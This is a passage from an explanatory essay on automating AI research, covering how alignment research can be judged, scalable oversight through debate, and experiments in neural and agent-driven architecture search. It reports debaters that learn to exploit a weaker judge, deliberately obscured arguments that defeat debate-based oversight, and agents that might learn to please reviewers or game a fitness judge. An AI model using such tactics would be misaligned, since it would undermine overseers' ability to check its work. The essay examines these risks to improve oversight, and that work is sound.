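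He also finds this only partly reassuring. Mistakes in safety assessments can do far more harm, and the solutions may come too late. Companies might automate capability research long before they turn to biology. Or they might train models on tasks with exact scores until the models are good at fuzzy tasks too, and models that powerful may be more likely to scheme.

A critic in the discussion of the essay doubted that companies need to solve the evaluation problem at all. A firm that hires a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. If an AI can make long-term plans, its owner can reward it when a project turns out well, even if the owner cannot judge the work along the way. This objection is strong, and it means that AI could become very profitable while methods for judging safety research remain poor.

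Carlsmith thinks the most important limit is that some alignment research is unusually hard to evaluate. People judge some research mostly by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can use experiments and mathematics to check their answers. He thinks most alignment experiments are like this, and that people can judge them reasonably well. In his third category, conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy and in predictions about the far future. They have a poor record of reaching agreement this way. An overall safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

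Another critic replied that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The critic had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The likely explanation was that one experiment had measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between the cells, not how long the cells took to reabsorb it. Carlsmith answered that this isn't conceptual research in his sense, because an experiment can probably test the explanation once someone proposes it. That is right, but someone still had to think of the explanation, and in the ten-study example nobody has. A reviewer can usually confirm a gap that an agent points out, but can't confirm an agent's claim that there are none.

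Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using the automated work to improve the methods people need for judging the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher as good as the best human ones without major conceptual advances that experiments couldn't check.

### Generalisation from easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge the work they care about, they could train agents on related tasks that they can judge and hope the skill carries over. For instance, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, where the right answer is known, and then have it design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. The tasks are similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models lie.

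Bowkis and colleagues point out that the training shows the agent only how models behave in the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty properly, an agent can predict their results perfectly and still misunderstand honesty. Developers also can't directly check whether the skill carried over to the harder task, because that would require judging the task.

Researchers can test how well a model generalises to harder tasks by using tasks that people can still grade. In Carlsmith's example, people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, so they train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Researchers have run weak-to-strong experiments on this principle, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Success on level 2 gives some evidence about level 3. However, if people grade levels 1 and 2 reliably, an agent that has learned to give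 correct answers will score the same on those levels as one that has learned to give answers that look correct to people. Their answers differ at level 3, where nobody can grade them.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper, distrusts generalisation past human level. In an August 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a DeepMind model called Sparrow. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it wrote viciously racist poems. He also said that a Go program trained for too long against a weak opponent learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. In the same way, an agent might learn to satisfy human reviewers and get worse at research.

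Sparrow dates from about 2022, and more capable models may generalise better. Irving accepts this possibility but thinks people rely on it too much. He recalls a similar disagreement with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, in 2018 or 2019. Present evidence can't settle the question, because no one has data from systems well above human level. Good performance on fuzzy tasks such as writing doesn't settle it either, because people can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train for it directly.

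### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is meant to improve the judging, usually by having AI systems help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. In debate, a much-studied version, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope that a debater defending a false answer must rely on a false step, which the opponent can point out, so that the judge has to check only that step.

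Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle an overall safety assessment. One reason is that some of the smaller questions it can be divided into are also fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how much can be learned about a large model from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned one, and experts may disagree. Dividing the assessment still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether they are.

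The other reason is correlation. Debate suits deductive arguments, where one bad step invalidates the conclusion. But an assessment combines many probabilities, and in the ten-study example every study is sound. An honest debater could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide whether its chance of being false is 2% or 20%, which changes the final risk estimate from 2% to 17%.

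Debate also has a problem with long arguments. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't stop a dishonest debater from giving an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. If only one of an argument's 1,000 steps is flawed, a judge who checks 50 steps at random will miss the flaw 95% of the time.

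Irving said in August 2026 that there was still no good solution to these "obfuscated arguments". Theorists have made some progress, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits part of it to an earlier protocol. The paper presents a new protocol with worst-case guarantees, and a proof that no protocol can do better without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. These guarantees are valuable, but they cover the rules of the debate and can't ensure that the judge answers the small questions correctly.

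*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate and reports mixed results. Debate helped judges most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Short debates without this advantage didn't make judges more accurate. In one experiment, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The paper's own finding that debate corrects the judgments of humans but not those of weaker AI models matters for automation, because human judges are slow and developers would like to replace them with AI ones.

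Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. It also notes that earlier work found smaller gains from debate over consultancy in areas such as mathematics and coding. Cooperation may sometimes work better than argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered stronger judges' results by about 3%. These results are only suggestive because they come from a single pair of advisers.

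Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, and current models are poor debaters. Irving says their accuracy drops after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue productively for hours. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could judge new research in string theory, however much AI debate they listened to. He adds that the immediate goal is easier, because people first need to judge research only at the level of the best human experts.

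### What would show that a remedy works

Researchers can test both remedies on problems whose answers are known but hidden from the judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge unaided. If non-experts reach the experts' verdicts with AI help, the method has improved their judgement. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers would give agents the notes and code from partway through a project and check whether the agents reach the conclusions that later held up. Researchers could also use these projects to test which kinds of training on easier tasks carry over to hard judgements.

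Neither test covers correlation unless researchers build it in. To do so, they could have agents predict sets of related events and check whether the combined probabilities are calibrated. In another proposal, which is closer to the real task, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. A useful version would include false assumptions shared across papers as well as mistakes in single papers. If reviewers found most of the planted mistakes but approved collections that rested on a false assumption, their method wouldn't be fit for overall assessments.

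Showing that a method is reliable would take many such trials. To be 95% confident that it wrongly approves fewer than 1% of unsafe cases, researchers would need to test it on about 300 unsafe cases without a wrong approval. Agents could make it practical to run that many trials. But the result would hold only for cases like those tested, which would all involve models weak enough for people to know whether they are safe. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models write down what they intend to do.

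Theory might help to bridge that gap. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others announced in June 2026, plans to have agents work on mathematical models of alignment as well as experiments, so that a false result would have to pass two different kinds of check. The proofs will be about simplified models, so the founders don't expect any proof to remove the need for experiments. They also say they aren't confident that automated alignment research will work in time, even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming.

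## Experiments: architecture search within a space set by people

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers used a lot of compute for architecture search with a fully specified performance target. They have mostly moved on from these experiments and increasingly have language models write new architectures as code. The experiments are still useful because later control experiments separated the search's contribution from that of the people who set it up.

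### The parts of a search

Every architecture search combines a search space, a method for choosing candidates from it, and a way to estimate how good each candidate is. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes a space of recurrent cells, small units that read text one word at a time and update a memory. Each cell has eight nodes, and each node applies one of four simple functions to either the cell's input or the output of one earlier node. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, so the space contains $8! \times 4^8$, or about 2.6 billion, cells.

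Fully training one of these cells took half a day on one graphics processor. Testing all of them would take a single processor about 3.6 million years, so the search method has to choose a tiny fraction to test.

Faster estimates of how well a design performs let a search test more candidates. On the CIFAR-10 images, full training took about four hours per design. Stopping weak designs early cut the average to 19 minutes. Weight sharing, in which all candidates use parts of one large trained network, cut it to less than a minute. But quick estimates can be wrong. When Li and Talwalkar compared four finalists from one search, the design that led after 100 passes through the training data came last after 600.

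People also made many choices outside the search. Most programs designed only a cell, and people decided how many copies to stack and how wide to make them.

### Three search methods

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a "controller" network to write out designs one choice at a time. For image networks, the choices included the size and number of filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer. A program trained each design on 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. It then moved the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

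$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b),$$

where $m$ is the number of designs in the batch, $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ choices in design $k$, $R_k$ is a reward that rises with the design's accuracy, and $b$ is a running average for earlier designs. If $b$ is 0.80, a design with a reward of 0.85 makes all its choices more likely next time, and one with 0.75 makes them less likely. The reward doesn't reveal which choice helped, so the controller needs many designs to learn from.

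Zoph and Le's image search trained 12,800 designs. The method used 800 GPUs for two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. The best design mislabelled 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. The best human design of a similar type had an error of 3.74%, though a more efficient version of it had 3.46%.

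The error rose from 5.50% to 6.01% when the controller could also choose how far each filter moves between positions, even though this larger search space still contained the simpler designs.

The gain on text was clearer. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the best recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

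Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution instead. Their program keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it picks 25 at random, copies the design of the most accurate one, and usually changes one connection or one operation. It trains the new network, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member. Removing the oldest instead of the worst guards against lucky training runs, because a design lasts only if its copies also score well after retraining.

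Each run used 450 GPUs for about seven days and tested 20,000 small networks. In five runs of each method, evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, and the two finished with similar accuracy. Both beat random search. The winning design, AmoebaNet-A, labelled 82.8% of ImageNet's test images correctly when enlarged to 87 million weights. The best human design in the comparison scored 81.5% and needed about 40% more arithmetic per image. (The comparison left out one human design, Squeeze-and-Excite-Net, whose published results used a different version of ImageNet.)

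Both methods train thousands of networks from scratch. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, avoided this by applying every candidate operation at once and taking a weighted average:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\,o(x).$$

If three operations have $\alpha$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. These values can change smoothly, so gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's ordinary weights, can adjust them too. At the end, the program keeps the strongest operations and discards the others. Formally, the problem is

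$$\min_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha).$$

DARTS adjusts the weights $w$ to minimise the error on the training images, and $\alpha$ to minimise the error on separate validation images. Finding the optimal weights $w^*$ exactly would require a full training run for each $\alpha$, so DARTS alternates small updates to $w$ and $\alpha$.

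Training $\alpha$ and $w$ on separate images is important. When Liu and colleagues trained both on the same images, the resulting designs had errors of 3.56% and 4.16%, both higher than the 3.29% error of the best of 24 random designs.

With separate images, DARTS reached 2.76% error after four GPU-days of search. NASNet-A, a later design from reinforcement learning, had taken 2,000 GPU-days to reach 2.65%, and the evolved AmoebaNet-B had taken 3,150 to reach 2.55%. DARTS cut the GPU time for search by a factor of at least 500, but its designs were slightly worse.

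### Random designs as a control

An elaborate method that picks better designs than chance should clearly beat random choice from the same space with the same compute. Few researchers had tested this properly. Li and Talwalkar found that one leading method had been compared with a single random design, and that DARTS had been compared with 8 random designs on text and 24 on images.

They kept the search space and most of the training procedure from DARTS, but chose the designs at random. In one version, a program trained each design briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated. It tried more than 700 designs for image models in nine GPU-days. The other version used weight sharing to score thousands of random designs and then retrained the most promising ones.

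| Design | Search cost (GPU-days) | Weights (millions) | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 3.3 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 2.2 | 3.03% |
| Best of 24 random designs | 4 | 3.2 | 3.29% |
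| PyramidNet (designed by people) | none | 26 | 2.31% |

On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS. A repeat with different random seeds reached only 56.5, and a human-designed architecture had already reached 54.4. On images, six runs of random search averaged 2.92% error, so DARTS probably kept a small advantage there.

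The main advantage of the searched designs over human ones was that they needed far fewer weights. The last row of the table also shows that they were not always more accurate. A later searched design, ProxylessNAS, beat PyramidNet with an error of 2.08% and 5.7 million weights.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the control to eight search methods and five image collections. For each combination they trained eight designs found by the method and eight random ones from the same space, using the same training procedure. They compared the averages:

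$$\text{relative improvement} = 100 \times \frac{\text{searched accuracy} - \text{random accuracy}}{\text{random accuracy}}.$$

The searched designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest improvement was 2.87%, and on CIFAR-10 no method gained as much as 1%. Most of the methods had been tuned on CIFAR-10, and the results varied more on the other datasets.

Training tricks had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs from the DARTS space with a basic procedure, then with several tricks added, such as longer training, wider layers and automatically altered images. Accuracy rose by more than three percentage points. With all the tricks, the best of the eight reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

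One reason is that people had filled the space with good designs, which left little for a search to gain. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the space, and their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the typical accuracy by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the hand-made arrangement of cells mattered more than the operations inside them.

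These findings apply to spaces of this kind. In the earlier experiments, reinforcement learning and evolution beat random search when each method could test thousands of designs. Random choice also works badly in a space where most candidates fail, as researchers found when they searched language model designs with fewer restrictions.

### Searches over Transformer designs

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a type of network that people introduced in 2017. Its central operation is self-attention, which updates the representation of each word using the other words in the text. The first major search over Transformer designs, in 2019, produced the Evolved Transformer. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the search's main finding was that convolution, which combines information from neighbouring words, works well alongside self-attention.

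That search cost up to $150,000 and used 200 of Google's specialised AI chips, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). The same paper describes a version of DARTS for Transformers that cost about $1,250 per search and gave slightly better results in three of four runs. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes how other researchers made the search cheaper by removing less important options from the space.

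*Primer* (2021) searched a much more open space, in which a candidate was a program made of simpler operations. The goal was training efficiency. A change that doubled the time per training step but tripled what the model learned from each example would count as an improvement, because the model would learn 1.5 times as fast. The evolutionary search tested about 25,000 programs, stopping the weaker ones early to reduce compute by a factor of 6.25.

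Random programs were nearly useless. Of those as long as a Transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search was therefore feasible only with a strong starting point, and it began from the Transformer. Most of the improvement came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the ReLU units and adding a small convolution inside self-attention. At 500 million weights, Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute of the Transformer it was compared with.

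### Whether gains carry over to larger models

These searches mostly tested small models, so they relied on the best small designs also being the best at larger scale. The ranking can change if some designs improve faster with compute than others.

As an invented example, suppose design A has an error of $5C^{-0.05}$ and design B has an error of $6C^{-0.07}$, where $C$ is training compute as a multiple of what the search uses on each candidate. At $C = 1$, A's error is 5 and B's is 6, so the search discards B. But the errors are equal at about $C = 9{,}000$, and at $C = 1{,}000{,}000$ B's error is 2.3 and A's is 2.5.

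Many designs found by search did work in larger models or on new tasks. Real and colleagues evolved AmoebaNet-A on small CIFAR-10 networks with 24 filters in the first layers. When they enlarged it to 448 filters and 469 million weights, it set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Zoph and Le put their recurrent cell into a Google translation system that engineers had tuned for a different cell, and the system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose by 0.5 points. Primer also kept a large advantage in bigger models, and at 1.9 billion weights it matched a Transformer's performance on new tasks with about a third of the training compute.

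DARTS had mixed results. Its image cell also worked on ImageNet, with an error of 26.7% against 26.0% for NASNet-A at a similar size. Its text cell narrowly beat the best human design in the comparison on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 55.7 against 56.0. On WikiText-2, another collection of text, it did much worse, with 69.6 against 63.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that Penn Treebank may have been too small to search on.

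Yang and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly by training 32 random designs with two different numbers of cells and comparing the rankings. Some designs moved by up to 18 places. The rank correlation was 0.54, which means about 77% of pairs kept their order. But retraining designs at the same depth with a new random seed gave a correlation of only 0.48. The reshuffling may be mostly noise among nearly identical designs, so it is weak evidence that depth itself changes which design is best.

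Better evidence comes from comparisons of more varied designs. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes or ones developed in the same codebase, so some of the original gains may have depended on details of the code. Automated search has this problem too, since it always runs in some particular codebase.

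Tay and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of architecture at a range of sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one could change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely between small and frontier models, traced much of that progress to its sources in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the main innovations Gundlach's team tested in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the move from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to Transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Many of the other innovations helped about as much at every scale.

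The evidence suggests that small tests can be fairly reliable for judging modest changes within one type of network. They are much less reliable for choosing between types, and that choice produced the largest gain of the period. Developers can reduce the risk by testing promising designs at several sizes and extrapolating, but each extra size adds to the compute the search needs.

### Where the search space came from

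The exact score let people have a program compare thousands of designs, and it gave them a clear measure to use when reducing the compute the search needed. People still had to decide which designs to include. Zoph and Le's recurrent search covered about $6 \times 10^{16}$ cells, but every cell received only the current word and a summary of the earlier ones. Self-attention needs access to the earlier words themselves, so no amount of searching in that space could have produced a Transformer. Inventing new types of network remained slow human work, which by Amdahl's law limited the overall speed-up.

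One response is to build the space from operations so basic that it contains nearly every learning algorithm. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave an evolutionary search only simple mathematical operations and had it build whole learning algorithms, including the rule for updating the weights. The search rediscovered simple neural networks. On small versions of CIFAR-10, it then found better algorithms that used known techniques, such as averaging the weights from different points in training. When data were scarce, it produced something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising examples.

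This is good evidence that a search can find important ideas that people didn't put in the space as ready-made parts. But people already had these ideas, and the tasks were small. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) says the approach requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Good designs also become rarer as the space grows, until the score gives as little guidance as IQ tests did in Clune's example of the bacteria.

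Jeong and colleagues instead have a language model build the search space. The model designs a network for the task and divides it into up to 20 slots with up to eight alternatives each, which allows about $10^{18}$ combinations, similar to the DARTS image space. An ordinary evolutionary search then tests up to 160 of these combinations. The full method beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including some from networks designed by human experts, though the main results come from a single run per task.

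The evolutionary stage cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7% on one image task but did not improve results on two others. The space still had to be narrow, because giving every operation its own slot would have allowed up to about $10^{90}$ combinations. Some weaker language models failed to build a usable space. The models that succeeded had learned about architectures from published research, so they still relied on human ideas, but nobody had to write a new space by hand for each task.

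## Experiments: architecture search by language-model agents

A language model can propose a new network by writing the program that defines it. The search can then reach any design the model can write, so people don't have to list the allowed parts in advance. The model has also learned from a great deal of published research, so its proposals are far better than random programs, and it can repair code that crashes. But searching over code also introduces new kinds of failure. A program might run but be far too slow, or it might give the network access to the words it is supposed to predict, in which case the network is useless despite its excellent score.

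### A search over programs

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that ran 1,773 experiments of this kind to find better forms of linear attention. A Transformer's self-attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention updates a fixed-size memory at each word, so doubling the length only doubles the computation, but details can get lost. The search began from DeltaNet, a human design that corrects old entries in its memory instead of only adding new ones.

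ASI-Arch has four modules:

- The Researcher takes one of the ten best designs so far, reads summaries of four others ranked between 11th and 50th, and writes a modified program along with its reasons. Automatic checks reject proposals that closely resemble earlier ones or that let the network see future words.
- The Engineer trains and tests the network. If the program crashes, the agent gets the error log and has to fix its own code. The system stops runs that are far slower than usual.
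- The Analyst compares the result with those of closely related designs to work out which change made the difference.
- The Cognition module stores ideas that a language model extracted from nearly 100 human papers on linear attention. When the Analyst identifies a weakness, the system looks up ideas for fixing it.

The list of best designs stayed fixed for the first 200 trials so that the agents would try varied ideas before copying early winners.

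People still restricted the search a good deal. They instructed the model to keep the network's width and its inputs and outputs, and prohibited any operation whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. That excludes ordinary self-attention, so this search could not have produced a Transformer either. The designs it produced are often closely related. All five finalists in the paper's first version run several paths side by side, such as a short-range filter, a long-range filter and DeltaNet's memory, and use learned gates to control how much each path contributes.

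### The score

ASI-Arch ranks designs by a fitness score with three equal parts:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\right].$$

The first part rewards a network for having a lower loss than DeltaNet, and the second for having higher benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly a network predicts the next word. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that magnifies small differences and limits the effect of large ones. The system discards any network whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network had access to future words.

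The third part is a score from another language model, which rates each design from 1 to 10 on criteria such as novelty, complexity and efficiency. On this scale, DeltaNet is a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human improvement on it, is a 10. Liu, Nan and colleagues added this judge because they thought a search guided only by quantitative metrics would lead to reward hacking.

However, the judge is also a proxy, and agents can learn what it scores highly. Suppose design A gets 0.60 on all three parts of the fitness score, and design B gets 0.55 on loss, 0.55 on benchmarks and 0.80 from the judge. B's fitness is 0.63 and A's is 0.60, so the search ranks B higher although A does better on both loss and benchmarks. The judge's score affects only which designs the search builds on, not the benchmark comparisons of the finalists, so those results don't depend on trusting the judge.

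### Results of the search

The 1,773 trials used networks with 20 million weights. ASI-Arch retrained about 150 of the candidates with 340 million weights, and Liu, Nan and colleagues count 105 of these as state of the art. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a later paper that covers the same search, describes them more plainly as designs that surpassed DeltaNet. The comparison was with other linear-attention designs of that size after a short training run, so it is not evidence about language models in general.

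Five designs went on to a final test with 1.3 billion weights. The best of them beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points across the benchmarks, while Mamba2, a human design from a related family, beat it by 0.34. The five designs' average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on benchmarks that the search had used and 0.29 on new ones. The gain may be smaller on the new benchmarks because they respond less to changes in architecture, or because the search partly fitted the benchmarks it used.

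Liu, Nan and colleagues give no error bars or repeated training runs for the 1.3-billion-weight models, so it is hard to tell whether 0.29 points is more than luck. They did run a shorter search twice, with a different language model and 120 trials each time, and the best fitness scores differed by 3.4%. This is decent evidence that repeated searches make similar progress, but fitness includes the judge's marks, and the reruns don't show how much a finished network's benchmark score varies between training runs.

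The claims have changed since the first version in July 2025, which called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". That version counted 106 state-of-the-art designs from about 400 retests, and its final test used models with only 340 million weights. The best design led DeltaNet by 1.97 points. Just over half of that lead came from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions on which DeltaNet scored 52% and every other model scored at least 58%. The current list omits one of the original designs, which appears to be SpectralContextMixer. Its small version had a much higher loss than DeltaNet's, but the original table marked this as an improvement.

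The first version also reported a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of state-of-the-art designs grew linearly with computing time. This is a weak result, because if the pass mark is fixed and about 6% of trials produce a passing design, the count will grow linearly even if the hundredth design is no better than the first. Evidence for such a law would have to show that the best design keeps improving, or that the new designs contain new ideas.

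### What a full-size search would cost

A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Each weight takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the network makes a prediction and four more when training adjusts it. A 20-million-weight trial on a billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A 1.3-billion-weight run on 15 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$, as much as 975 small trials.

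| Stage of ASI-Arch | Models trained | Weights | Tokens | Cost of each, in small trials | Cost of the stage, in small trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | 1 | 1,773 |
| Retest | about 150 | 340 million | 1 billion | 17 | about 2,550 |
| Final test | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 975 | 4,875 |

The entire search used less compute than two of the final runs. Testing all 1,773 designs at the final size would have taken as much compute as 1.7 million small trials, nearly 190 times as much as the three stages together. The difference in hardware time is probably smaller, because small networks tend to use a GPU inefficiently. In the first version, a retest took about 25 GPU-hours and a small trial took 5.6, so the retest took 4.4 times as long on the hardware, though it used 17 times the compute. Even so, a search like this depends heavily on small-scale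 results holding at larger scales.

In a partial check using the 105 designs, benchmark scores at 20 million weights barely predicted which designs would do best at 340 million. The ten designs with the highest scores at 20 million beat Gated DeltaNet by an average of 1.35 points at 340 million, and the ten with the lowest beat it by about 1.3. The top scorer at 340 million, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at 20 million, while the highest-scoring small model, HyenaMAFR, was about average at the larger size.

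Reductions in training loss carried over better to the larger models. The ten designs that reduced the loss most at 20 million weights reduced it by an average of 0.051 at 340 million, compared with 0.029 for the ten that reduced it least at 20 million.

Noise probably explains much of this. The small trials used only 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks, so the random choice of questions gives the average score a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as many of the differences between designs. Loss is far less noisy because it is averaged over a huge number of predicted words. The check is only partial because all 105 designs had already passed both rounds. Small trials may still have been good at weeding out bad designs, but these results would not show it.

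### Fewer, larger trials

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), agents tested only 63 designs, but each had about 150 million weights and trained on roughly 14 billion tokens. By the same estimate, one of these trials took about 110 times as much compute as a small ASI-Arch trial, and the 63 together took about four times as much as all 1,773 small ASI-Arch trials. A final run with 1.3 billion weights took as much compute as 58 of the 63 trials, so the increase in compute from a search trial to the final test was far smaller than in ASI-Arch.

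The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 human design that uses a matrix as its memory. Their best design adds a second memory, a single list of numbers. The list provides the same background information for every word, while the matrix's output varies by word. The network first corrects the list, then uses the matrix for the remaining error. An agent found this order after another agent had tried the reverse, which improved word prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval.

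The search used three measures: word prediction, common-sense reasoning, and retrieval, which tests whether the network can find a fact planted in a long text. To save time, the agents used a quick version of the retrieval test, in which the network doesn't have to write out an answer. The new design scored 50.0% on the quick test, against 28.9% for Gated DeltaNet-2. Its lead on the full test was much smaller, at 29.8% against 25.8%, and in larger networks with 1.3 billion weights it was only 67.3% against 66.9%.

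Liu, An and colleagues trained four designs at 1.3 billion weights, and the new one was still the best in every category they tested. It beat the strongest human design by 0.6 points on common-sense reasoning and by 0.2 on retrieval from real documents, a test the search had never used. These margins are small, but all four models were trained with the same amount of compute, so extra compute doesn't explain them.

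To test how much the choice of target matters, Liu, An and colleagues repeated the search with word prediction as the only goal. The winner was better at predicting the last words of short passages from novels than the winner of the three-part search, with a perplexity of 46.4 against 52.3. But its common-sense score was 42.3%, lower than the 43.6% of the human design the agents started from. The researchers point out that a word-prediction score averages over a huge number of words, while the answer to a question may depend on one or two of them. A popular automated-research program by Andrej Karpathy uses a prediction score of this kind as its only target. A search with such a target, however precisely specified, may produce a network that predicts words better but reasons slightly worse.

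### Plateaus

An agent can use a precise score to detect when an idea has failed, but it still has to come up with the next one. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) studied this problem in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. At University College Dublin, they let one agent work on an image classifier for about ten weeks. It tested roughly 100 hypotheses, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent kept and built on changes that improved accuracy and undid the rest.

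Image Transformers normally use attention to compare regions of a picture, but this network had to compare channels, each of which responds to some feature across the whole picture. Safdar and Saadeldin chose it partly because the standard recipes wouldn't fit.

On CIFAR-10, the agent raised accuracy from 69.7% to 96.6%. About 80% of the gain came from its first hypothesis, to add a feedforward layer to each attention block. Ordinary Transformers already have these layers, so most of the improvement came from adding a standard part that the weak starting design lacked.

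The agent made several more useful changes in the next dozen hypotheses, but only six of the 29 after that improved the score, by an average of 0.17 points. Some of those gains may have been luck, since chance alone moves a score of around 95% by roughly 0.2 points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

Safdar and Saadeldin ended the plateau by giving the agent access to research papers, allowing it to change more of the code, and telling it to look for new mechanisms. The share of hypotheses that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The average successful change was no larger than before, but there were more kinds of change left to try. They note that they changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the papers alone.

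Several lessons from CIFAR-10 did not hold when the agent moved to a network almost four times as large and to CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of image instead of ten. Training on blends of two images had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points but now raised it by 0.77. Removing a method that randomly skips layers during training had raised accuracy by 0.46 points but now lowered it by 0.60. The agent had carried over its old settings without checking them, and started retuning only when people told it to. The dataset and network size changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the reversals.

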